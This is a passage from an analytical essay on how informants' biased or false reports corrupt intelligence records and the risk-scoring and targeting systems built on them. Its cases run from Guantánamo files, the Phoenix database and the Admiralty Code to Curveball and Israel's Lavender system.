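The charge of deliberate deception is therefore unproven, but there is better evidence that the arrangement was one-sided. The same analyst notes that the Americans, reportedly the CIA, shared a base at the airport with Puntland's intelligence service. If Galmudug had no such access, the Americans would usually have heard only one side of a local feud, from people they worked with every day. Krishna and Morgan's results suggest that hearing from somebody from Galmudug might have helped, but that a second adviser with Puntland's bias wouldn't have.

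The al-Shabaab label may not have affected the decision to fire. In November the military defended the strike on the grounds that the men had attacked a partner force, which would apply to a clan militia as much as to al-Shabaab. Yet for about six weeks the official position was that the strike had killed nine al-Shabaab fighters. The correction probably came in large part because the men had two governments to protest on their behalf.

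### Guantánamo

At the American prison in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, interested people supplied information both when they handed men over and later, when prisoners talked about each other. In *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) cite BBC figures for 517 prisoners. American forces had captured only about 5% of them, while others had handed over about 86% in Afghanistan and Pakistan, after a campaign that offered large bounties for anyone suspected of links to al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Someone who sold a stranger for a bounty needed his story to hold up only until he was paid. By the same figures, 92% of the prisoners were not al-Qaeda fighters. Some of them may have fought for the Taliban, so this isn't a count of innocent people, and the figures don't show how many captors collected a bounty.

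American analysts then wrote an assessment of each prisoner and rated how dangerous he was, using a 17-page guide. According to a New York Times article republished by NDTV, the guide included instructions to look for a Casio F91W watch, which al-Qaeda had handed out on a bomb-making course but which shops sold all over the world. Under the guide, a man without travel documents might have been trained to throw them away, a man who said he was a farmer or a cook might be using a standard cover story, and a man who refused to cooperate might be using a resistance technique. This was close to calculating a risk score by hand from a list of features.

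Much of the rest came from other prisoners. After the assessments leaked, reporters for the news service McClatchy found that analysts had used statements from eight prisoners to help build cases against some 255 others, about a third of all the men ever held there. Their article, republished as Truthout's *WikiLeaks*, gives a count for each of the eight. The counts add up to about 400, so the 255 files cited between one and two of these prisoners on average, and in some files one doubtful witness could seem to back up another.

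Prisoners had a lot to gain by talking. The Times reported that a man could win favour with his interrogators by suddenly remembering that he had seen a fellow prisoner at a training camp. One Saudi, Abdul Bukhary, admitted that he had deliberately misled interrogators to get rewards. Analysts still cited him in the files of a dozen other men, without mentioning his admission. Prisoners also talked to avoid pain. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whose information appears in at least 38 files, told the CIA that he had invented links between Iraq and al-Qaeda to escape mistreatment or torture by Egyptian interrogators. Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA waterboarded at least 83 times, appears in about 127 files.

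The most widely cited of the eight was a Yemeni named Basardah. An interrogator advised against using him as early as May 2002 because he had mental and emotional problems and didn't know much. In January 2006 he told interrogators that another prisoner, Saeed Hatim, had operated heavy weapons on the front lines in Afghanistan, and the government used this claim to justify holding Hatim. In 2008 an analyst was still questioning whether Basardah had first-hand knowledge, and remarked on how many of his fellow prisoners seemed willing to incriminate themselves to him. Officials were pleased enough with his work to use one of his identifications as an example in a guide to "threat indicators". A judge ordered Basardah's release, in part because his cooperation had effectively cut his ties to al-Qaeda.

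McClatchy counted at least 131 files that used Basardah's information, and the Times counted 30. Neither fully explains how it counted. McClatchy's total includes files in which analysts had only inserted his remark about the guilt of everyone caught at Tora Bora, the mountain region to which Osama bin Laden had fled. If the Times counted only files in which Basardah talked about the prisoner himself, that could explain most of the gap. Different source documents are a less likely explanation, because the two outlets' counts for Abu Zubaydah are much closer, at about 127 and "more than 100". Both of the Basardah counts are unusually high for a source whose knowledge an interrogator had called limited.

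Analysts recorded their doubts about these witnesses in the witnesses' own files. According to Truthout, the warnings rarely appeared in the files of the men whom the eight accused. For example, an analyst assessing Hatim would write down what Basardah had said about him, but the note that Basardah was unreliable would be in Basardah's file. Someone reading a file like Hatim's would see an eyewitness account and have no reason to look further. An engineer who built a training set from the ratings would be in the same position, even if the agency handed over every file in full.

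Judges learned some of this because prisoners went to court and the government had to show its evidence. Analysts had rated one prisoner, Alla Ali Bin Ali Ahmed, "high risk", and four witnesses said they had seen him in Afghanistan, but Judge Gladys Kessler concluded that she couldn't rely on any of the four. American military doctors had said that one of them suffered from psychosis, while the witness's own assessment described him as "in overall good health". The government argued that its case was a mosaic of many small pieces. Kessler answered that a mosaic is only as good as its tiles. Her reasoning is sound because several pieces may come from the same doubtful witness, in which case they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

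That doesn't mean most of the men were harmless, and analysts also erred towards trust. They believed an Afghan who said the Taliban had conscripted him as a driver, and he was sent home in 2004. He was really a militant named Abdullah Mehsud, and he went on to plan an attack that killed 31 people. The courts sometimes sided with the analysts, and one appeals judge called a prisoner's story "phonier than a $4 bill". Muhammad al-Qahtani retracted his statements after harsh interrogations, but an analyst argued that other information supported what he had first said. A later government review agreed with some of the old assessments and disagreed with others. The eight informants may have been right about some of the 255 men, but the files are poor evidence of which ones.

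### The Phoenix file

Anyone who looked up Basardah's own file could find the warnings about him. But two careful scholars who had the Phoenix Program's entire computer database couldn't tell what one of its columns meant.

Phoenix began in 1968 as a joint South Vietnamese and American effort to pool information about civilians working secretly for the Vietcong, the communist insurgents. Police, soldiers and militias used the information to kill or arrest suspects or to get them to defect. Clerks transferred the paper reports to punched cards, and the final database covers July 1970 to December 1972. *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass, 2015) reports that the database lists 73,712 suspects, of whom 15,438 were dead, 22,215 had been captured, 12,103 had defected and 23,943 were still at large.

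Local people supplied much of the information, and some had personal reasons to lie. Kalyvas and Kocher note that local militias are the recorded source of the intelligence for nearly 56% of identifications in the database. They quote an American adviser who knew of a source who erased three generations of family debt by reporting the creditors as Vietcong. A South Vietnamese colonel said that men in one of the special units accused women who had turned them down. A CIA adviser sometimes wondered whether a man on the blacklist was only a business or political enemy of a local official.

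From the beginning of 1971, the program classed a suspect as "confirmed" if three independent sources, or one "irrefutable" source, had identified him as Vietcong, and as "unconfirmed" otherwise. About 11% of suspects were confirmed. Kalyvas and Kocher could not find out what counted as a source or how officials judged independence, so three members of the indebted family might have counted as three independent sources.

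When Kalyvas and Kocher compared the two groups, they got a startling result.

| Fate of suspects, from January 1971 | Confirmed (8,079 people) | Unconfirmed (50,889 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 4.5% | 20.3% |
| Captured | 1.4% | 32.2% |
| Defected | 0.2% | 15.3% |
| Still at large | 93.9% | 32.1% |

The people with the least evidence against them seemed to have suffered most. Kalyvas and Kocher thought this was because the confirmed suspects were mostly real Vietcong, who had an organization to hide them, while innocent people slept at home and were easy to catch. This fit other things they knew about civil wars, such as the case of a Greek village where the Germans caught only the men with no link to the partisans, because the others had gone to sleep outside the village.

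They then estimated how many innocent people the program had caught. They assumed that it killed or captured real Vietcong at one rate, $p_v$, and innocent people at another, $p_i$, and that confirmation made no difference to either rate. If $V$ and $I$ are the numbers of Vietcong and innocent people, and the subscripts stand for confirmed and unconfirmed, then

$$p_v V_c + p_i I_c = 475, \qquad p_v V_u + p_i I_u = 26{,}733.$$

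The numbers on the right are the people killed or captured in each group. The unconfirmed group was about six times as large as the confirmed group but had 56 times as many victims. With both rates fixed, the difference had to come from the mix of people, so the unconfirmed group must have contained a much larger share of innocent people, and the program must have caught innocent people far more often than real agents. After making one more assumption about how much the mix differed, Kalyvas and Kocher concluded that Phoenix had killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real Vietcong agent. For killings alone, the figure was at least 4.7. *Fog of War*, their short article for general readers, connected the result to malicious accusations by people settling local scores.

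They considered whether the data might be misleading because confirmation took time and only suspects who stayed alive long enough could be confirmed. They thought this unlikely, because officials kept collecting information on captured suspects but hardly ever confirmed them, and because the gap between the groups didn't close over time. These tests were sensible, but they relied on the column that was wrong.

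Douglass found the mistake by studying the database's empty cells, which make up nearly half the total. He used a clustering program to group the suspects by which of their cells were empty, and the groups matched two different paper forms. Officials filled in a biographical record, the only form that dealt with confirmation, for suspects who were still at large, and 25,638 people entered the database that way. For the other 48,074, officials filled in a neutralization record after the person had been killed, been captured or defected.

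The original computer stored "confirmed" as 1 or 0, so a suspect whose form didn't include that question got a 0. When technicians later converted the data to a modern format, they changed the zeros to "No" instead of "missing". The converted data therefore listed all 48,074 people on the neutralization forms as unconfirmed suspects, although nobody had recorded whether they were confirmed.

Suppose an office has 100 forms for living suspects, with a box marked "confirmed" that officials have ticked on 30 of them, and 100 forms for dead suspects, with no such box. If a clerk enters "No" wherever there is no tick, the resulting file will show 30 confirmed suspects, all alive, and 170 unconfirmed suspects, 100 of them dead, so confirmation will seem to have prevented deaths. A model trained on this file to predict which suspects end up dead would learn the same false association, and would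 still do well on any test that used records from the same office.

Kalyvas and Kocher's own article reported that the database had a current address for nearly 64% of confirmed suspects and an arrest warrant for nearly 23%, compared with less than 1% of unconfirmed suspects in each case. They took this to mean that the program had tried harder to find the confirmed suspects, which made its failure to catch them more striking. But Douglass lists addresses and arrest warrants among the details that normally come from the biographical form. More likely, officials had little reason to fill in a current address for someone who was dead or detained.

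In Kalyvas and Kocher's table, about 6% of the confirmed suspects had died, been captured or defected. Douglass gives 6.6% for biographical records as a whole. This suggests that confirmation made little difference among people who entered the database on the same form. The evidence is weak, though, because the two figures cover slightly different periods and Douglass suspects that some of the updates to biographical records are coding errors. He concludes that confirmation may have mattered, but that the database can't show whether it did.

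The correction removes the ratio of 38 to 1 and the evidence that the guilty were safer than the innocent, but it doesn't show that Phoenix was accurate. It doesn't weaken the stories about debts and rejected suitors. The program also treated everyone in the database as Vietcong, so the database has no category for people who turned out to be innocent. By Douglass's figures, about 25,600 of the people whom the program counted as neutralized had not been on any list of suspects beforehand, and roughly 6,100 of those were killed. For those killed, the first surviving label may be the one that an official wrote down after the shooting. Douglass allows that some people died in ordinary fighting and that the program then claimed the credit.

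The database gives "agent or informer" as the source of identification for about a third of the people it counted as neutralized, but Douglass's list of its fields includes none that shows which informer it was. Another 7,249 people have the source "other", which the official was supposed to explain by hand on the back of the worksheet. Those explanations never reached the computer. If the Americans had caught the man who was reporting his family's creditors, they could not have used the database to find the other people he had named.

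## How intelligence services grade sources

An officer who takes a report from an informant usually records how far he trusts it. NATO armies use the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. The officer grades the source with a letter and the report with a number, so that an analyst who never meets the informant can decide how much weight to give the report.

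| Letter | The source | Number | The report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 are not the worst grades. They mean that the officer doesn't know enough to choose one of the others.

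The letter depends mostly on the source's history, although American guidance also lets an officer lower it over doubts about the source's trustworthiness or competence. The number depends on whether independent sources confirm the report, whether it makes sense and whether it fits what the army already knows. The NATO standard, in a copy posted by ETURWG, a research group on uncertainty, requires officers to consider the letter and the number independently. A habitual liar's report could in principle get an E1 if several independent sources confirmed it, and a trusted agent's report could get an A5 if it were absurd.

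Suppose the fuel trader tells the officer that her competitor takes money across the border to the insurgents every Thursday. She has never told him anything before, so he has no record to judge and grades her F. He finds nobody else who has reported the same thing, so he can't give the report a 1. But the story makes sense, since insurgents need money and somebody has to carry it, and it agrees with the border log, which shows the competitor crossing every Thursday. American guidance gives a 2 to an unconfirmed report that is logical and consistent with other information, so he files it as F2.

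The officer has followed the rules and still marked a false accusation "probably true". He chose the 2 mainly because of the log, which would look the same if the competitor were only buying fuel. If the trader's brother tells another officer the same story, and neither officer knows that she and her brother are related, the report becomes an F1. If the trader then gives accurate tips about petty smugglers for a year, her letter will rise to a B or an A, and her next lie will start with that higher grade.

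The rules can also count against someone who tells the truth later. In ETURWG's copy, an item that "positively contradicts previously reported information" gets a 5, meaning "improbable". If a customer who had seen the competitor's accounts explained that the Thursday money pays for diesel, an officer who applied this wording literally would give the explanation a 5, because the trader spoke to the army first.

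The grade F2 doesn't show the analyst that the trader also sells fuel. If the officer suspected her motive, he could lower her letter, but the analyst would see only the low letter and wouldn't know whether the officer doubted her because she was a business rival or because she drank.

### The British police scheme

British police use a similar code, which the College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* (2026) explains. Here the number describes the source, who is reliable (1), untested (2) or not reliable (3). Officers should give a 1 only if they think the source is competent and her past intelligence was true. The letter mostly describes how she knows what she is reporting. Information gets an A if she witnessed it herself. If somebody told her, it gets a B when independent intelligence supports it and a C otherwise. D is for information that officers can't assess, such as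 an anonymous call, and E is for information they suspect is false. A final letter, P or C, shows how they may share the report.

This separates eyewitnesses from people repeating gossip, which the Admiralty Code doesn't do directly. But a liar can claim to be an eyewitness. If the trader says she watched her competitor hand over the money, her report is graded 2A, while an honest neighbour who admits he only heard about it gets a 2C. The guidance tells staff to question sources and try to corroborate untested ones before acting, and either step might expose her lie.

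The College of Policing guidance lists motive as one of several possible reasons for grading a source 3. Staff write the reason in a risk assessment, which they are not allowed to send outside the intelligence unit. They must also leave out of the report anything that would show how close the source was to the events. This protects informants, since a suspect's friends could easily identify one from a description such as "business rival" or "former wife". But an outside agency that used the report in a risk score would get the 3 without the reason for it. And if the officer never suspected the trader, he would not have recorded a motive at all. Neither the police scheme nor the Admiralty Code requires officers to record what each source stands to gain.

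### What officers do with the grades

In practice, officers use few of the 36 combinations in the Admiralty Code. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises a study, published in 1968 by J. D. Baker and two colleagues, of how officers graded short intelligence reports during an American Army field exercise. Officers graded fewer than half the reports. Of those they graded, 87% had a matching letter and number (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and B2 alone made up nearly three-quarters.

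This isn't necessarily a mistake. As Samet points out, if an officer knows only who made a report, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true. But the two grades then record a single judgment, and an analyst who sees B2 may think the report passed two separate tests. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who reviewed grading systems in 2019, suggested less charitably that B2 is popular because it lets an officer present a report as valuable without seeming gullible or overconfident.

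Baker and a colleague did a follow-up study of officers taking an intelligence course. The officers' letter grades differed from the school's answers about one time in seven, and their number grades differed about half the time. Giving them a flow chart of simple questions didn't help.

Samet studied how readers interpreted the grades. He tested 37 Army captains who had nearly finished a course for intelligence officers, in two sessions two weeks apart, and left out another 12 who had given incoherent answers. In one task, the captains imagined that the enemy was about to attack one of two camps. One report named camp X and another named camp Y, and the captains knew only the reports' grades, such as A3 for one and C1 for the other. In each of 100 such pairs, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the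 time in the first session and 78% in the second.

In another task, the captains saw half of a grade and estimated the chances of each possible value for the other half. Ten of the 37 treated the letter and number as unrelated, as the Army's manual required, while the other 27 expected them to match. When Samet asked directly, 24 of the captains said they couldn't truly make the two judgments independently.

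He also asked how likely a report with each grade was to be true. The averages ran from 96% for A1 down to 14% for E5. An E1 report averaged 75% and an A5 report 38%, so the captains trusted a confirmed report from an unreliable source far more than an improbable one from a reliable source. One step down in the number lowered the estimate about as much as two steps down in the letter.

That is reasonable if the confirmation is independent. But an interested informant can easily make up for a bad reputation by having a relative repeat her story to a different officer. Samet raised a version of this problem when he asked whether a 1 means more than a 2 if a few sources have confirmed each other by reporting the same highly improbable thing.

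The captains mostly agreed on the order of the grades but not on what each grade meant. "Fairly reliable" (grade C) meant a 40% chance of being true to one captain and an 80% chance to another. Those are odds of 2 to 3 and 4 to 1, a sixfold difference that neither captain would have learned of from the grade.

Samet's captains judged bare codes, and 16 of them had never used the system before the course. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) also used bare codes, but it tested more people, first 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and then 175 members of the public from Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades, such as A1, A5 and E1, and used sliders to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be and how likely they would be to use it. They answered most of the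 questions twice so that the researchers could check whether their answers were consistent.

Better letters and better numbers each raised all the ratings. Unlike Samet's captains, these participants usually gave the letter and number about equal weight. The main exception was trustworthiness, where the letter counted for more, even though the question was about the information and not the source. The analysts and the public gave similar answers, so training in intelligence work doesn't seem to have made much difference.

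Using a new measure of error, Kelly and colleagues found that both the analysts and the public were most consistent about mildly mismatched grades, such as A3. The analysts were least consistent about matching grades, such as A1 and E5. In 2023, Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues had reported that people were less consistent when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5. Kelly and colleagues, who included Mandel, concluded that this result was probably due to how the earlier study measured error. Matching grades tend to get ratings near the ends of the scale, where the old measure tended to give lower errors. When the researchers reanalysed the 2023 data with the new measure, mildly mismatched grades again had the lowest error.

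The new measure mildly penalises extreme ratings, so it may have its own bias. A fairer test is to compare C3 with A5 and E1, since all three should get ratings near the middle. In the 2023 data, people rated C3 more consistently than E1, but the difference between C3 and A5 could easily have been due to chance. So conflicting grades may make people somewhat less consistent, but nobody has shown it convincingly.

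### Proposals for replacing the grid

Samet wanted to replace the letter and number with a single probability that the report is true, based on everything the officer knows. The army would still keep a running record of each source's accuracy, perhaps separately for different kinds of information.

Irwin and Mandel have a similar idea. They argue that phrases like "usually reliable" are too vague and that a tidy code hides how subjective the judgment is. They would replace the fixed grid with flexible guidelines, including a list of questions for analysts. Analysts would estimate the probability that the information is accurate, as a number, and revise it as more information comes in. In 2024 they also suggested having several people evaluate the same information and combining their answers.

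Numbers would remove the confusion about what "fairly reliable" means, but they would not by themselves make the judgments better. As Samet warned, about 70% of the reports that officers rate at 70% ought to turn out to be true, and the army can check this only if it later finds out which reports were true.

Icard's *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) is part of a different line of work, which would sort messages into descriptive categories. The source is honest, imprecise or dishonest, and the content is true, indeterminate or false. This would at least separate liars from people who make mistakes, but the officer has to work out that the trader is lying before he can record her as dishonest. Her stake is much easier to discover, since he could find out that she sells fuel by walking down her street.

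### Two sources on Iraqi weapons

A warning about a source is useful only if it reaches the people who use the source's reports. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. Almost all the evidence came from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. He talked to a foreign intelligence service, which passed about 100 reports to Defense HUMINT, the Pentagon agency that collected information from human sources. Only three other sources supported the claim, with one report each.

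Defense HUMINT did nothing to check whether Curveball was honest, because it saw itself as a conduit and believed validating him was the analysts' job. The CIA's analysts could check only whether his story was plausible. They found it detailed, technically feasible and consistent with what they already thought Iraq was doing. Images of one site showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used, but the analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to fool them.

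Under the Admiralty Code, the analysts could have given Curveball's reports a number for credibility, but they had no good basis for a letter grading his reliability. In their joint assessment of October 2002, the agencies blurred this distinction by calling him a defector they deemed "credible". They apparently meant that his claims were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would take the word to mean that he was reliable. They also attributed the claim to multiple sources without explaining that Curveball had supplied nearly all of the information.

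An American official who met Curveball in 2000 thought Curveball had a terrible hangover and informally told the CIA. In April 2002 a second foreign service wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said. The CIA analysts working on Iraq's weapons knew about these concerns and still trusted his reports.

In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about Iraq's alleged biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, both major official US investigations found that this part of his speech relied mainly on Curveball. Accounts differ on whether the CIA's leaders had been warned about him. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* describes testimony that an officer had warned the CIA's deputy director, John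 McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator. An officer also described warning the director, George Tenet, by telephone at about midnight before the speech. McLaughlin and Tenet said they didn't recall these warnings. McLaughlin (2005), in *Statement of John E. McLaughlin*, added that nobody had given him the warning in writing and that the meeting wasn't on his calendar. He thought that if a foreign official had called Curveball a possible fabricator, somebody should have issued a formal notice immediately.

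But a formal notice had already failed with another source. He came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and he had also described mobile laboratories. The CIA and a foreign service concluded that he was making things up. In May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it didn't withdraw his report. Analysts were using the report again by July. It contributed to the October assessment and to Powell's speech, and nobody told Powell about the notice.

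This is close to what happened at Guantánamo, where warnings about a witness stayed in his own file. To prevent this, an agency would have to attach the warning to every report he had made, and then find everything analysts had written based on those reports.

Curveball helped confirm his own story. After the invasion, he looked at photographs of two trailers that soldiers had found and identified parts that he said resembled those in the mobile factories. A CIA assessment described the trailers as probable weapons plants, but investigators later concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The fuel trader also helped confirm her own report when she identified her dead competitor as the insurgent she had reported.

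### A grade as an input to a model

Engineers might use source grades in a targeting system so that a report from an A source raises a man's score more than a report from a D source. They could also give labels from higher-graded sources more weight in training. Either way, they have to turn the letters into something a program can use.

The obvious method, writing A as 5, B as 4 and so on down to E as 1, makes every step equal, which doesn't match how Samet's captains read the grades. On average they gave a report from a completely reliable source an 86% chance of being true, and the figure fell by 13 points from A to B and by 21 points from C to D. F is a bigger problem because it doesn't belong on the scale. If engineers write it as 0, or leave it blank and someone later fills in the blanks with zeros, the model will score a new informant as less reliable than a known liar. That is roughly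 how the Phoenix database came to list thousands of people as "unconfirmed".

Engineers can avoid these mistakes by giving each grade its own column and letting the model learn how much weight to give it. They then don't need to specify what officers meant by a B, because the model can learn from past cases how often B reports were followed by the label "insurgent". But if three-quarters of the graded reports are B2, as in Baker's exercise, the grades can't distinguish those reports from one another. And unless someone has checked the labels independently, the model may learn only how often officers believed B sources, which they probably did often.

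Even an accurate record is an average, so it can hide a lie about one enemy, as the bus driver's did. A liar can also build up a good record on purpose. If the trader gives the officer 19 true tips about smugglers before falsely accusing her competitor, she will probably have an A when she lies. Even if the officer discovers the lie, the trader will still have been right 95% of the time.

A jealous shopkeeper is unlikely to spend a year earning an officer's trust to tell one lie, and if he did, the army would still get 19 good tips. A paid informant or an enemy agent might well be that patient. An informant can also build up a good record through years of honesty, then lie about a neighbour after a quarrel. Samet's idea of keeping separate records for different kinds of information would help more if the army separated reports by the source's stake as well as by subject. But this would require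 many reports of each kind, which the army won't have for most informants.

### Does it help to tell the reader?

The simplest remedy would be to state the informant's stake in the report ("sells the same goods as the accused"), but research on advice suggests that analysts would then discount the report too little. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When the estimators knew about this conflict of interest, they discounted the advice somewhat, but the advisers also exaggerated more, and the estimates were worse than without disclosure.

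An informant might not exaggerate more in response, since the officer can note her stake without telling her. But the analyst would still have to decide how much to discount her report, and people seem to be bad at this when a source is weak. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, gave 22 enlisted men reports from sources whose reliability they knew and asked for the odds between two explanations. Compared with the correct calculation, the men generally gave too little weight to reports from good sources. They became less cautious as the sources got worse, and usually gave too much weight to reports from the least reliable ones.

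Johnson thought that many of them first worked out what the report would mean if it were true and then multiplied by the source's reliability. A made-up case shows why this goes wrong. Suppose that 90% of insurgent couriers, but only 10% of other drivers, park outside a certain house at night. If an officer saw the competitor's truck there himself, the odds that he was a courier would rise by a factor of 9. Now suppose the officer hears about the truck from a man who gets such things right only 60% of the time. If he says the truck was there ($R$), then

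$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{courier})}{P(R \mid \text{not a courier})} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 1.4.$$

The report should hardly change the officer's mind. If he multiplied 9 by 0.6 instead, he would raise the odds by a factor of 5.4, nearly four times the correct factor. If the trader would report the truck whether or not it was there, the correct factor would be 1.

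Johnson's subjects knew how reliable each source was, but an analyst who reads "sells the same goods" has to guess at it. A program could do the arithmetic for him and, with enough independently checked reports, estimate how much less accurate business rivals are than other informants. But officers often would not know that an informant had a stake. The go-betweens in Afghanistan who took money to pass on other people's grudges had no visible quarrel with the accused, so an officer would have left that column blank. An analyst or a model could then easily treat the informant as having nothing to gain.

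## Informants' reports in today's targeting and risk-scoring systems

No one has publicly traced an AI system's error to an informant's false label. But armies and agencies use informants' reports in or around such systems, and it is sometimes clear which of the four routes a report takes: as a training label, as an input to a trained model, as the reason to look at someone, or as confirmation afterwards. Civilian agencies have published the most about this and armies very little, although a false report to an army can do the most harm.

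### Lavender

The most detailed account of a military system that scores people is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call into Israel's war in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war told the reporters that the army used a program named Lavender to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, the program marked about 37,000 people, or 1.6% of the 2.3 million residents, as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers then approved air strikes on many of them in their homes.

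The program's training labels came from a list of known operatives. It learned what these people had in common and searched for the same features in everyone else. Human Rights Watch (2024) links this to a February 2023 talk in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. It used positive-unlabeled learning, a method that doesn't require a list of innocent people. In the training data, some people are labeled "militant" and many more have no label.

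This can work surprisingly well if the list is a fair sample of the militants. Write $L=1$ if a person is on the list and $Y=1$ if he really is a militant. If the army has found the same fraction $c$ of every kind of militant, and has listed nobody else, then

$$P(L=1 \mid x) = c\,P(Y=1 \mid x).$$

Suppose the army has found a fifth of the militants and put them on a list. Of 100 men with one profile, 50 are militants and 10 are on the list. Of 100 men with another profile, 5 are militants and one is on the list. The program will give the two groups scores of 10% and 1%. Both scores are a fifth of the true rate, but they are in the right order, so the army can still tell which group to suspect more.

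The ranking goes wrong when the list includes people who aren't militants. If the army also lists 10 of 100 rescue workers, none of them militants, rescue workers will score as high as the group in which half the men were militants. This error can't be corrected from the data, because nobody has labelled the other 90 rescue workers innocent.

One of +972's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, described something like this. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. He worried that the program would mark more civilians by mistake because these employees phoned and messaged much as other civilians did. This is one man's account, and the Israeli military rejects the investigation's claims. If he is right, the false labels came from a loose definition, not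 a lie. Under such a definition, a neighbour could also have supplied a false label by truthfully saying that a rescue worker was employed by Hamas.

The public doesn't know how the army identified each person on the list as an operative. It may have used intercepted calls, captured documents, prisoners' statements or paid agents. Armies usually get some names from informants, so some of these very likely came from informants too. But nobody outside the army can tell whether informants supplied 1% of the labels or half of them.

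More is known about the inputs. According to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted, a person's score could rise if he often changed his phone number or address, if his name appeared in Hamas files, or if he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. None of these is an informant's tip, but the last depends on whom the army counts as a known militant. Suppose the fuel trader's lie led the army to add her competitor to its list, and he took orders through a WhatsApp group. If the program checked group members against the current list, all of his customers in that group would now share a group with a known militant. Their scores could rise the same day, before anyone had retrained the model.

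However, the Israeli military said in a statement quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* that officers used Lavender "to cross-reference intelligence sources" and that it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. The military also denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. This denial is hard to reconcile with the talk by its own officer, although Lavender could be a database that stores scores from another tool. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

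The military's description doesn't rule out informants. It may even make their involvement seem more likely, because a database for comparing intelligence sources is a natural place to store informants' reports. But the "sources" could also be only intercepted calls and photographs.

A tip probably matters less in Gaza as a reason to look at someone, because the Israeli army already collects data on nearly everyone. But Sylvia (2025) describes another Israeli model that analysts can ask about specific people, and a tip would be an obvious reason to ask.

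### Checking a machine's suspicion with a person's word

In published accounts, human sources most clearly play a role after Lavender has marked someone. Two people familiar with the system told the Post that a rule had required two pieces of "human-derived intelligence" to validate each of Lavender's predictions, and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times officers had to confirm only that the target was male, as +972's sources also said.

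"Human-derived" could mean a report from an informant or anything a human analyst had worked out, such as the meaning of an intercepted call. If it includes informants, the army was using them for the fourth route, confirmation, though they were confirming a suspicion generated by a program instead of their own earlier report.

This should make some lies less likely. The fuel trader chose her victim, but when an officer asks an informant about a name from a computer, the informant will usually have no grudge against that person. He may still have a reason to say yes, because officers may pay for useful answers or lose interest in a source who never knows anything.

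Suppose 80% of the people above the threshold are operatives, so the odds that any one of them is an operative are 4 to 1. Confirmation from an informant who would confirm half of the operatives and 5% of the others raises those odds tenfold, to 40 to 1, or about 98%. Confirmation from a second, equally good informant whose mistakes are independent of the first's would raise them to 400 to 1. But an informant who says yes to every name leaves the odds at 4 to 1, and so does a second one like him. So the old rule would have protected people only if the informants sometimes said no.

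The confirmation might also come from the informant whose report led to the score. If an informant's word put a man's cousin on the list of known operatives, and the man's score is high because he often calls his cousin, the same informant's view of the man isn't independent confirmation. To notice this, an officer would need to know where the score came from. The Post's sources said individual analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sourcing. A former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew which it was.

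Accounts differ on how much time analysts have for such checks. The Post reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings to attack. Five hours might be enough to find out that an informant owed the target money. But one of +972's officers said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, which is barely enough time to listen to a voice on the phone. The military replied that an analyst must independently examine every target and that its tools have made the process more accurate. These accounts may describe different units or different weeks of the war.

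### The 90% figure

According to +972's sources, the army allowed officers to rely on Lavender after intelligence staff tested it about two weeks into the war. The staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had marked and found that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. If that rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 of them had no such affiliation.

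The sample of 300 people was large enough that chance alone would rarely move the result by more than three or four percentage points. The bigger problem is that "affiliation with Hamas" is broader than membership of its military wing. If the checkers used the same loose definition that the engineers reportedly did, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

The rate also depends on the threshold. One senior officer told +972 that on days when they ran out of targets, they attacked people with lower scores. Those people were presumably less likely to be militants, so a rate measured on a higher-scoring sample would be too optimistic for this group.

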